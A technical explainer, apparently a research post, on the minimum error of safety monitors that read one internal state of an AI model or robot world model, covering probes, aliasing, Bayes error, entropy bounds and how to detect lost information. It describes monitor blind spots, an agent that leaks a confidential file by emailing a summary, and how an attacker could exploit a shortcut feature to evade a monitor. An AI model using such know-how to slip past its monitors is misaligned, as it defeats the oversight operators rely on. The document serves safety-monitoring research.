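# Safety monitors that read one internal state: their minimum error, and when they need action or outcome history

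## What does a single-timestep safety classifier see, and what must it decide?

A safety monitor scores a running AI system and raises an alarm, or blocks an action, when the score crosses a threshold. Some monitors use a second language model to judge the text of a conversation or the log of an agent's actions. Others use internal numbers that the system's neural network already computes. A single-timestep classifier is the simplest monitor of this internal kind. Its only inputs are the system's internal representation at the current step and, sometimes, the action the system proposes.

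Classifiers much like this one already run in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Google DeepMind trains on the internal states of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar classifier for conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Roboticists use the same idea to check a planned motion before the robot carries it out.

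### Latents and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every token position. Researchers call this vector an activation or a hidden state. It is a kind of latent representation, or latent, which is a vector inside a model that encodes the model's input or situation at a given step.

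Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, monitor agents that type commands into a computer's shell. Just before the agent writes its command for step t, they take the activation at one chosen layer, at the last token of the text the model has in front of it. That vector is z_t. On top of it they train a probe, a small classifier whose input is a model's activations. Theirs is linear:

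g(z_t) = σ(w·z_t + b)

The vector w has one weight for each number in the latent, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training requires a set of steps labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. An optimiser adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily.

A robot takes in camera images and sensor readings, where a language model takes in text. A world model is a learned model that encodes these observations into a latent and predicts how the latent changes under actions, so that a planner can predict an action's effects before the robot takes it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a latent of 544 numbers in one simulated task. They trained a small network on latents from observations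 labeled safe or unsafe, so that it gave safe ones a positive score and failures a negative one. Roboticists call this network a failure classifier, and it does the same job as a probe.

### What goes into the monitor

A single-timestep classifier has the form g(z_t) or g(z_t, a_t), where a_t is the action the system proposes at step t. The second form is standard in robotics. For example, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a safety filter as a function of the latent and the proposed action. The filter either lets the action through or hands control to a backup policy such as braking.

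A history monitor has the form g(h_t, a_t), where h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t) is the record of observations and actions so far. Outcomes of earlier actions, such as an error message from a tool or a bump against a wall, enter this record as later observations or as a separate log. *ToolSafe* (2026) uses this setup for agents that call software tools, giving the monitor the candidate action, the full interaction history, the user's request and the tool descriptions. A history monitor can also read the model's internal states instead of text, as *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) does to score whole agent trajectories.

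### Unsafe state, unsafe action, unsafe trajectory

"Unsafe" can describe the present state, the proposed action or the whole trajectory. Papers often use the word for all three, but a classifier trained on one of these labels may be of little use for another.

For the state label, take the robot arm that Nakamura and colleagues had lift an open bag of Skittles. Once the sweets lie on the table the state is a failure, and one clear image is enough to tell. But the robot may already have yanked the bag so hard that the sweets will spill whatever it does next. Nakamura and colleagues count these doomed states as unsafe too, and find them by computing a value for each latent:

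V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

Here ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's score and z′ is the next latent that the world model predicts after action a. Roughly, V(z) is the worst score the robot will get if it acts as safely as it can from now on, and a negative value means it cannot avoid failure. Whether it can depends on how fast the bag is moving, which a still photograph would not show.

An action label also depends on a_t. Mootz and colleagues simulate a ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. Each action is five short pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards. A ball at rest in open space can have both safe and hazardous actions available, so g(z_t) cannot label both correctly without the action. They also made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball position, velocity and push, moving only the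 block so that the push is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A monitor therefore needs the block's position as well as the action, but not the ball's earlier path.

A trajectory can be labelled unsafe even when none of its steps is. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the organisation. Each step looks acceptable alone, but together they leak data. To detect the leak when the email is sent, the monitor needs information about what the agent read earlier. To detect it sooner, the monitor must also forecast what the agent will do next, and that forecast depends on the task. From recorded runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate that an agent at their "mild" risk level has an 85% chance of committing a violation within five steps in research and communication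 tasks, but less than a 5% chance in system administration. Most of their labels come from rules about which tool accessed which file. These rules cannot distinguish a properly cleaned summary from a leaked one, so the 85% may be too high.

This label also needs a time horizon. In their model, every agent that runs unsupervised for long enough commits a violation with probability 1, so the answer to "will this end in harm?" is yes for every state unless the question specifies a number of steps.

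In practice, labels for the current moment get mixed up with labels for the whole conversation, partly because labelling a finished conversation is easier than labelling each moment in it. Cunningham and colleagues had labels for whole exchanges but wanted a probe that scores every token as the model writes. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, and only one of them turns harmful later. The shared opening is then labelled 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other, and ordinary cross-entropy training pushes the probe towards 0.5 on harmless text. This is aliasing, where one representation has two different labels, and it sets a lower limit, the Bayes error, on the error of any classifier. They changed the loss so that tokens the probe scores as harmless contribute almost nothing to it. In effect, they trained the probe to recognise harm once it appears rather than to predict the trajectory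 from its opening.

Luo and colleagues use separate labels for the command the agent is about to write (the current-step label) and the command after it (the lookahead label). *StepGuard* (2026) has separate labelling instructions for single actions and full trajectories, but its single-action rule marks an action unsafe if it "materially advances a harmful workflow", so applying the rule requires knowing the workflow.

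### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor flags a case if the score it assigns is at least a threshold τ. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that score below τ, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that score at or above it. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Robotics papers tend to choose the allowed miss rate first. Mootz and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from held-out cases so that the probability of a chosen error stays below a stated level. They scored one hazardous action from each of 598 held-out episodes and, for a 2% level, set the threshold at the 11th lowest score (0.02 × 599, rounded down). A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. Allowing fewer misses made the filter refuse more safe actions. With their planner's latent, it refused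 4% of safe actions at the 20% level, 30% at the 2% level, and 67% at the 0.2% level.

Chat services focus on avoiding false alarms, since nearly all of their traffic is harmless and every false alarm annoys a customer. Kramár and colleagues pick a threshold by minimising a weighted error, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has weight 50, the miss rate has weight 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks has weight 2.

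To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations in which a model's answer could do serious damage. Their preferred probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. With false alarms held to 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a monitor with the probe's rates would catch 43 of the 100 dangerous conversations in a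 million and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Readers also need to know which label a classifier was scored against to interpret its AUROC. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a probe on a tool-using agent perfectly separated runs exposed to the risk from clean runs (AUROC 1.000), but among the exposed runs it only weakly separated those heading for an unsafe action from the rest (AUROC 0.672).

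### Why read only one step

The main reason to monitor a model with a probe is that it takes little extra computation: the model has already computed its activations, so the only added work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 floating-point operations per token. A pass through a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues report that probes reduce computation by a factor of more than 10,000 compared with language-model classifiers, and McKenzie and colleagues report a factor of about a million. The ratio depends on the comparison model and on which computation is counted. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), for instance, counts a text monitor's whole forward pass but only the computation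 that a probe adds. That is fair for a company that runs its own model, but an outsider without access to the activations would have to run the model as well.

The savings need not reduce accuracy much on easy tasks. In a preliminary test in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters judged the harmfulness of prompts better than GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, though both were already old models.

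False alarms also matter less when the probe is only a first filter. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together refused 0.05%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7% overhead to inference, and that Anthropic puts the overhead of its probe-based screening at about 1%. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using inference in the external deployment of its model Astra for misalignment, and that OpenAI says this takes significant compute.

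Monitors also differ in how much delay they add. A probe's score is ready before the next token or command goes out. The language-model judge that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested took 588 milliseconds per step with no memory of earlier steps, and 646 with the last three steps in its prompt. A monitor that rereads an agent's whole log has more to read with each step.

This is an argument against rereading long transcripts with a large model, but it doesn't rule out using history. Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor tracks three facts about the agent: the most sensitive data it has touched, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor's look-up takes less than 0.01 milliseconds per step, although classifying an ambiguous action still requires a call to a language model.

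### One time step can still carry memory

A single-timestep classifier reads one latent, but the encoder that produced that latent may have taken in far more than one timestep. In the shell agents that Luo and colleagues monitor, the model computes z_t from its entire context (the task, every earlier command and every response from the machine). It takes experiments to determine whether the activation at the last token retains the parts of that context that matter for safety.

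World models vary more. The encoders in the ball-and-maze experiment take the current and previous camera frames along with the ball's position and velocity, so their memory is one frame long. Nakamura and colleagues describe an encoder that combines the new observation with a latent predicted from the previous one, so information can in principle pass from step to step indefinitely. *AnySafe* (2025) uses the same arrangement. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the latent of a language-model agent as an encoding of its last H steps, where H can be as long as the context window.

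The probe itself can also have memory. The production probe for Claude carries one number from token to token, a moving average of its own scores. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes that pool all the tokens of a conversation worked best, while a probe on the last token alone did consistently badly. So several of the best-known activation probes are not strictly single-timestep classifiers, and their results do not necessarily apply to g(z_t).

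Even a latent computed from a long history can lack information needed to choose safely. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the latent as a learned summary of all past observations and actions, and points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something a safe choice depends on. In its example, a robot approaches an obstacle it can no longer see. If the latent has lost the obstacle's position, the world model may predict a clear path and the planner may take it.

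## How does lost information set a minimum error?

Suppose an agent is about to send a request to a server outside its organisation. The request is unsafe if the agent read a confidential file earlier in the run and safe otherwise, but its text looks the same in both cases. The agent read such a file in 30% of the runs that reach this point. A monitor that reads only the current latent can distinguish these runs from the others only if the file left a trace there. If it left none, the monitor gets the same input in both cases and has to treat them alike.

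### Aliasing

Mootz and colleagues prove in one line that aliasing (one latent for situations with different labels) forces errors on their safety filter, r(z, a). If two states have the same latent, r returns the same verdict for a given action in both, so if the action is safe in one state and hazardous in the other, one of the verdicts is wrong. The proof holds however r works, so it applies to a linear probe, a large neural network and the value function of Nakamura and colleagues. More training data does not remove the error.

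Information can be lost in the observation or in the encoder. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent. If the observations differ but the encoder maps them to the same latent, another encoder trained on the same observations may still separate them. In the agent's case, the software around the model may have cut the file reading from the context to save space, so no layer of the model holds it. If the reading is still in the context but the one activation the probe uses has no trace of it, another layer or token position might hold it.

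In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax passes 72°C. A colour camera can show that wax has melted, but it does not measure temperature. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour plus infrared images, with a learned safety filter on each. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed 85% of the time. That is the failure rate of one trained filter, and a better one might fail less often on the same colour images.

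Two latents made of hundreds of numbers are almost never identical, so in practice aliasing is a matter of degree. Safe and unsafe cases fall in the same region of the latent space, in proportions that vary by region. The error floor summarizes those proportions in a single number.

### The Bayes error

Let Y be the safety label, with Y = 1 for unsafe, and let Z be the latent. Define

η(z) = P(Y = 1 | Z = z),

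the share of unsafe cases among all cases with latent z. A monitor that flags z is wrong in a share 1 − η(z) of those cases, and a monitor that accepts z is wrong in a share η(z). The best it can do is pick the smaller of the two. Averaged over all latents, this gives the Bayes error:

error floor = E[ min( η(Z), 1 − η(Z) ) ]

A monitor reaches the minimum error by flagging z whenever η(z) is above ½. If it also sees the proposed action A, the same analysis applies with the pair (Z, A) in place of Z.

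In the file example, the blank latent is one that contains no trace of the reading. It gives η = 0.30 for every run, so the best rule is to accept every request, and the minimum error is 0.30.

Suppose the latent holds one bit that records whether the agent read a confidential file, but noise flips the bit in 10% of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 300 are unsafe, and the bit shows "read" in 270 of them. Of the 700 safe runs, it wrongly shows "read" in 70. So 340 runs show "read", of which 79% are unsafe, and 660 show "not read", of which 4.5% are unsafe. The best rule flags the runs that show "read" and accepts the rest. It wrongly flags 70 safe runs and accepts 30 unsafe ones, so the minimum error is 100/1,000, or 0.10.

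### Compression cannot lower the floor

Let h be the full history up to the request, and suppose the model computes Z from h. The minimum error for monitors that read only Z is at least as high as for monitors that read h, because a history monitor can compute Z from h and then apply any monitor g(Z). This also holds if the encoder adds random noise, because a history monitor can add the same noise.

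This is a case of the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give the same argument for any decision with any payoffs. They call one signal a garbling of another if a further, possibly noisy, step produces it from the other. The garbled signal is never more useful than the original for any decision. A theorem by David Blackwell adds the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, then the other is a garbling of it.

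A second proof shows when compression does damage. Several histories may end up at the same latent z, and η(z) is the average of their individual values η(h). The function min(p, 1 − p) is shaped like a tent with its peak at ½. It is concave, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values:

min( η(z), 1 − η(z) ) ≥ E[ min( η(h), 1 − η(h) ) | Z = z ]

The two sides are equal if all the merged histories lie on the same side of ½, because the same decision is then best for all of them. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) illustrates this with two inputs whose probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95. A classifier that only has to name the more likely class can treat them as one input without increasing its error, but a forecaster who has to report the probability needs to distinguish them. In the file example, each history determines the label,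 so η(h) is always 0 or 1 and the floor given the history is zero. The blank latent merges histories from both sides of ½, which raises the floor to 0.30.

The inequality holds only if the latent Z comes from the history h alone. If the log leaves out the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the latent may still reflect that prompt, and a monitor that reads a single latent could then have lower error than one that reads the log. How much a monitor gains from a complete history depends on the task, as discussed in a later section.

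### The floor in bits

The Bayes error is hard to compute. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) write it in *BOLT* as an integral over the whole input space and point out that this integral is intractable in high dimensions, even if the exact distributions are known. Researchers therefore often use entropy, which gives upper and lower bounds on the error.

The entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p is

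h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when p = ½. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) = E[h₂(η(Z))] is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the monitor has seen the latent. For a binary label, the two bounds are

h₂(error floor) ≥ H(Y|Z) and error floor ≤ H(Y|Z) / 2.

The bound on the left is Fano's inequality, which is a lower bound on the floor. Both bounds follow from the concavity of h₂. Let e(z) = min(η(z), 1 − η(z)), so that the floor is the average of e(Z) and H(Y|Z) is the average of h₂(e(Z)). Since h₂ is concave, the average of h₂(e(Z)) is at most h₂ of the average of e(Z). This gives Fano's inequality, H(Y|Z) ≤ h₂(floor). For the upper bound, concavity means that h₂ lies on or above the straight line from (0, 0) to (½, 1), so h₂(e) ≥ 2e for every e from 0 to ½. Averaging both sides gives H(Y|Z) ≥ 2 × floor.

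Several people found the upper bound independently. Sason and Verdú credit Baladová, Chu and Chueh, and Hellman and Raviv (*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, 2017). Hu and Xing think Kovalevskij may have found it first, in 1965 (*Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, 2012).

For the latent with the flipped bit, H(Y|Z) = 0.34 × h₂(0.79) + 0.66 × h₂(0.045), or about 0.43 bits. The bounds put the minimum error between 0.087 and 0.21, and its true value is 0.10. For the blank latent, H(Y|Z) = h₂(0.3), or about 0.88 bits. The bounds are then 0.30 and 0.44, and the true minimum error is 0.30.

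Hu and Xing derive a tighter upper bound using the base rate, which is the share of the rarer class (here 0.3). For the flipped bit, their formula lowers the upper bound from 0.21 to 0.16. The formula uses the entropy of Y that remains once the monitor's yes-or-no decision is known. This equals H(Y|Z) for a one-bit latent, but the two differ for richer latents, where only the looser bound of H(Y|Z)/2 is safe to use.

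### More information can come with a higher floor

Mutual information, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), is the number of bits by which the latent Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y. A latent with more mutual information can still have a higher minimum error, because the bounds above allow a range of minimum errors for each amount of information, and these ranges overlap.

One signal can carry almost twice as much information as another about whether a case is unsafe and still have a higher minimum error. Suppose that half of all cases are unsafe. The first signal shows the correct label half of the time and is blank otherwise. It carries 0.5 bits, and because the monitor has to guess when the signal is blank, the minimum error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second signal always shows a label, but the label is wrong 20% of the time. It carries 1 − h₂(0.2), or about 0.28 bits, and its minimum error is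 0.20.

The flipped and erased signals are at opposite ends of the range the bounds allow. Fano's inequality becomes an equality when every latent value leaves the same amount of doubt, as with the flipped signal. The upper bound becomes an equality when each latent value leaves the answer either certain or 50/50, as with the erased signal. Information that makes a likely answer certain reduces entropy a lot but errors only a little.

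Let e be the share of erased signals and p the share of flipped ones. *Capacity regions of two new classes of 2-receiver broadcast channels* (2009) gives exact thresholds for comparing the two kinds of signal, and *Capacity Theorems for Broadcast Channels with Two Channel State Components* (2015) restates them. The erased signal carries at least as much information at every base rate as long as e ≤ h₂(p), which is 0.72 for p = 0.2. But the flipped signal is a garbling of the erased one only if e ≤ 2p, which is 0.4 for the same p. The threshold is 2p because replacing every blank with a coin toss turns a signal erased 40% of the time into one that is wrong 20% of the time. At e = 0.5, the flipped signal is no longer a garbling of the erased one, so by Blackwell's theorem it must be better for some decision. One such decision is guessing the label at even odds.

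The flipped signal's advantage depends on the base rate. Its floor is lower than the erased signal's only if between 40% and 60% of cases are unsafe. At a base rate of 30%, the flipped signal's floor stays at 0.20, while the erased signal's is 0.15. With other noise levels, though, a signal that carries less information can still have the lower floor at 30%. In the file example, a bit that flips in 10% of runs carries 0.46 bits of information and has a floor of 0.10, while a bit that is missing in 40% of runs but correct whenever it is present carries 0.53 bits and has a floor of 0.12.

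When two signals have the same error, we can tell which is more useful if one is a garbled version of the other, but not from how much information each carries. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) quotes a lemma on symmetric binary channels, which treat both labels alike. Among all such channels with a given error, the erasing one is the best in Blackwell's sense, meaning that all the others are garbled versions of it, and the flipping one is the worst. So a latent that sometimes visibly loses the file reading is more useful than one that sometimes gets it wrong, when both have the same error.

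Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the faulty inference in a proof in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*. They build a graph from past trajectories of language-model agents and use it to train a detector that flags likely mistakes among proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Their theorem compares the graph representation S with a text-sequence representation U of the same trajectory. They assume that S keeps everything in the trajectory that bears on the label. The data-processing inequality then implies that the minimum error with S is no higher than with U, and that part of the theorem is right.

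They also claim that S has a strictly lower floor whenever it carries more mutual information than U, because more information gives a smaller lower bound on the error. But a smaller lower bound does not imply a smaller error. Sevetlidis's probabilities give a counterexample that meets their assumption. Two histories are equally common, with a 0.55 and a 0.95 chance of being unsafe, and S separates them while U merges them. S then carries about 0.17 bits about the label and U carries none, yet both have a floor of 0.25. Proving that S has a strictly lower floor requires showing that U merges histories that need different decisions.

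Their claim that the graph needs fewer training samples has the same problem, since it compares two lower bounds. The derivation also treats the samples as repeated observations of a single label, but each trajectory in a training set has its own label. In their experiments, the graph detector beat text classifiers by more than 5% on average. These problems don't undermine that result, but they do mean that the theorem cannot explain it.

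### When harm is rare

The minimum error cannot exceed the share of the rarer class, as Hu and Xing note, because a monitor can always give the more common answer. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a monitor that accepts everything has an error of 1% but misses every unsafe request.

The minimum error is then also a poor way to compare latents. Suppose the bit still flips 10% of the time, but the base rate is 1%. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are unsafe, and the bit shows "read" for 90 of those and for 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 8% of the "read" cases are unsafe, so the rule that makes the fewest errors accepts every request. The minimum error is 1%, the same as for the blank latent, although a monitor could use this latent to catch 90% of the unsafe requests.

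Published accuracies can mislead in the same way. In one of Zheng and colleagues' test sets, from a trip-planning benchmark, 4,210 of the 4,541 cases are labelled "no error". A detector that always outputs "no error" would be 92.71% accurate, and the graph detector was 92.75% accurate. In the wax experiment, a linear probe on the colour images had an accuracy of 0.870 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.626. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe cases the probe catches and the share of safe cases it accepts, and chance is 0.5. With infrared images alone, accuracy was 0.969 and balanced accuracy was 0.983.

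One remedy is to weight the two kinds of error differently. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the floor becomes E[min(c·η(Z), 1 − η(Z))]. With c = 20 and the 10,000 requests above, the blank latent's best option is still to accept everything, which gives 100 misses and a weighted error of 100 × 20 = 2,000. Flagging "read" gives 990 false alarms and 10 misses, for a weighted error of 990 + 10 × 20 = 1,190, so the weighted floor distinguishes the two latents.

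The other remedy is to leave the base rate out and look at the two classes separately. Let P₁ be the distribution of latents in unsafe cases and P₀ the distribution in safe cases. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to any one set of latents. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A monitor flags some set of latents. Its detection rate (1 minus the miss rate) is the probability of that set under P₁, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of the same set under P₀. The two rates therefore cannot differ by more than TV:

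detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

If TV is 0.3, for instance, a monitor allowed to flag 1% of safe requests can catch at most 31% of unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, it would catch at most 31 and raise 99 false alarms. No classifier or threshold on that latent can catch more at the same false-alarm rate. For the blank latent, TV is 0, so a monitor catches unsafe requests no more often than it flags safe ones.

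With equal priors, the minimum error is (1 − TV)/2, so the highest balanced accuracy a latent allows is (1 + TV)/2. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues prove the minimum-error formula using a "hinge" divergence, which equals TV for two distributions. The wax probe's balanced accuracy of 0.626 means that its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by about 0.25, so the TV of the colour latent is at least that large. It may be larger, since a better classifier might achieve a larger gap.

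The bound can be loose at the low false-alarm rates that operators want. The flipped bit has TV = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so at 1% false alarms the bound allows a detection rate of 81%. But the bit wrongly shows "read" in 10% of safe runs. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor can flag only one in ten "read" cases, so it catches 9% of unsafe runs. The bit that is missing in 40% of runs never shows "read" in a safe run, so a monitor can flag every "read" without a false alarm and catch 60% of unsafe runs. The table compares the latents at the original base rate of 30%.

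| Latent | Information about the label | Minimum error | TV | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms | Safe requests refused at zero misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0 bits | 0.30 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| Bit flipped in 10% of runs | 0.46 bits | 0.10 | 0.8 | 9% | 100% |
| Bit missing in 40% of runs | 0.53 bits | 0.12 | 0.6 | 61% | 40% |

The measure in the last column suits a robot's safety filter, where a single miss can mean a crash. To miss nothing, a monitor has to refuse every latent value that occurs in any unsafe case. With the flipped bit, even "not read" occurs in some unsafe runs, so the monitor has to refuse everything. Mootz and colleagues call the share of safe cases refused this way the latent's overlap, and prove that no filter can refuse a smaller share without missing an unsafe case. Because real latents hardly ever repeat, Mootz and colleagues first group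 similar latents and actions into cells, and their proof covers filters that make one decision per cell.

The flipped bit has a lower minimum error, but the missing bit does better on both measures that matter for a strict monitor. An operator should therefore choose the error measure before comparing latents.

### One label, one distribution, one latent

Each label has its own minimum error, which can be low for "unsafe now" and high for "unsafe soon". In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, a robot tips an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. From the colour images, a linear probe could tell whether rice had already spilled with a balanced accuracy of 0.988. It was harder to tell whether rice was about to spill, because a full bottle and an empty one look the same. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only system put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half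 of the motions that went on to cause one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it did so for only one such motion.

The floor also applies to only one distribution of cases. If the share of runs with a file reading rises from 30% to 50%, the blank latent's floor rises from 0.30 to 0.50, while the flipped bit's floor stays at 0.10. The floor can also change with what else tends to happen in runs with a file reading. Suppose that agents that read confidential files also had longer conversations in the runs used to study the monitor. A latent that encodes only conversation length would then have a fairly low floor. That floor would rise sharply if short conversations with file readings became common, and an attacker who knew about the shortcut could cause this deliberately.

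The minimum error applies only to the internal state that the monitor reads. Even if it is high at one layer and token position, a neighbouring layer may contain the missing information, or a second encoder might recover it from the same observations.

A trained classifier's error can also be far above the minimum for the latent it reads. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with walls at −1 and 1, and its latent contains its exact position x, which is uniformly distributed between them. Call the robot unsafe when it is within 0.5 of either wall. Position determines the label, so the minimum error is zero. A linear probe on x can apply only one threshold, so at best it flags one of the two danger zones and misses the other, for an error of 0.25. Ranking cases by x gives an AUROC of only 0.5. A small nonlinear network would solve the task.

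Sevetlidis lists the possible reasons for a failed probe: the information may be absent, the probe may be too simple, the sample may be too small, or the training may have gone wrong. Only absent information raises the minimum error. Suppose an encoder keeps the file reading as a tiny difference deep in the decimals of its latent. The Bayes error allows any function of the latent, so the minimum error is zero, even though no practical amount of data would let anyone train a classifier to reach it. For the same reason, any classifier's error on the true distribution is an upper limit on the minimum error, but a classifier's failure doesn't set a lower limit.

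## How can lost safety information be detected in a real system?

When a probe fails on a latent, the latent may lack the safety information, or the probe may be too weak to use it. A stronger probe is easy to train, but missing information calls for another encoder or sensor. Most of the usual measurements can show that a latent contains the information, but very few can show that it doesn't.

### What a probe can prove

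A probe's error limits the floor only from above. Estimates of mutual information look like a way around this, but the common ones rely on a probe too. Kim and colleagues use a bound by Barber and Agakov. If Q(Y|Z) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label Y, then

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − E[ −log₂ Q(Y|Z) ]

The expectation on the right is the probe's cross-entropy in bits. It equals H(Y|Z) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. This average is never negative, and the estimate is lower than the true information by exactly this amount. In the corridor example, the robot's position determines the label, so the latent carries 1 bit of information about it. The best logistic probe on the position outputs ½ everywhere, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the estimated information is zero.

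The floor is also at most half the cross-entropy, because the floor is at most H(Y|Z)/2 and H(Y|Z) is at most the cross-entropy. Accuracy and estimated information therefore have the same weakness, because a bad score on either can occur even when the information is present. A good score shows, up to sampling error, that it is present.

### Lower bounds from nearest neighbours

Proving that information is missing takes a lower bound on the floor. Cover and Hart derived a well-known one in 1967 from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the closest training case. With unlimited data, the closest case has practically the same latent as the new one, so both are unsafe with the same probability η. Their labels then disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). Let N be the average of this, which is the classifier's error, and let F be the floor. For two labels,

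F ≤ N ≤ 2F(1 − F), and therefore F ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2N)) / 2.

To see why, let e = min(η, 1 − η), so that F is the average of e. The disagreement probability is 2e(1 − e), which is at least e because e is at most ½, so its average is at least F. It is also concave in e, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most 2F(1 − F).

In the file example, N = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the blank latent, and the lower bound of 0.30 equals the floor. For the bit that flips in 10% of runs, N is 0.168, so the floor must lie between 0.093 and 0.168. Its actual value is 0.10.

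*Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) uses this bound to study how reliably an eavesdropper can guess which web page a person is loading over Tor, an anonymity network, from the encrypted traffic. A lower bound on the eavesdropper's error would hold for every classifier they might use. But the bound is only valid as the amount of data grows without limit. In a finite sample, the nearest neighbour may be far away and have a different η, which tends to make N, and therefore the supposed lower bound, too high. The bound can then exceed the true minimum error and make it look as if information is missing when it isn't.

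This happened in Cherubin's results, where the bounds estimated from raw packet sequences were higher than those estimated from summary features of the same sequences, even though processing cannot lower the minimum error. The true minimum for the raw sequences must therefore be at least as low as for the features. We also cannot derive from theory how much data would be enough, because, as Cherubin notes, nobody can prove a convergence rate for any Bayes error estimate without further assumptions about the distribution.

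*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) measured how much data these estimates need, using artificial two-class problems with known Bayes errors. Nearest-neighbour methods did best overall among the estimators that assume nothing about the distributions. They needed at least 1,000 samples per class to keep 95% of the estimation errors within a range of 5 percentage points, and 2,500 with only four features. On one problem with 20 features and 1,000 samples per class, the nearest-neighbour error overestimated the Bayes error by up to about 10 points. World-model latents have hundreds of dimensions and language-model activations often have thousands. Both may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, which would reduce the data needed by an unknown amount.

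A researcher can check an estimator on real data by adding label noise, as *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) does. Flipping each binary label with probability ρ changes the minimum error from F to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)F, and a sound estimate should change in the same way. But the error of any fixed classifier follows the same formula, so a weak probe would also pass. The check can expose an erratic estimator, but it can't distinguish a weak probe from an uninformative latent.

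### Estimating the floor without the latent

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, avoid the problem of high dimensions by leaving the latent out of the calculation. They start from soft labels, which give the probability η_i that case i is unsafe instead of a plain yes or no. If θ is the share of unsafe cases, the lowest possible balanced error is the average of

½ · min( η_i / θ, (1 − η_i) / (1 − θ) ).

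Balanced error is 1 minus balanced accuracy. With correct soft labels and a known θ, 1,000 cases give an estimate within about 0.02 of the true value with 95% probability, regardless of how many numbers the latent contains. A similar estimator exists for the best possible AUROC.

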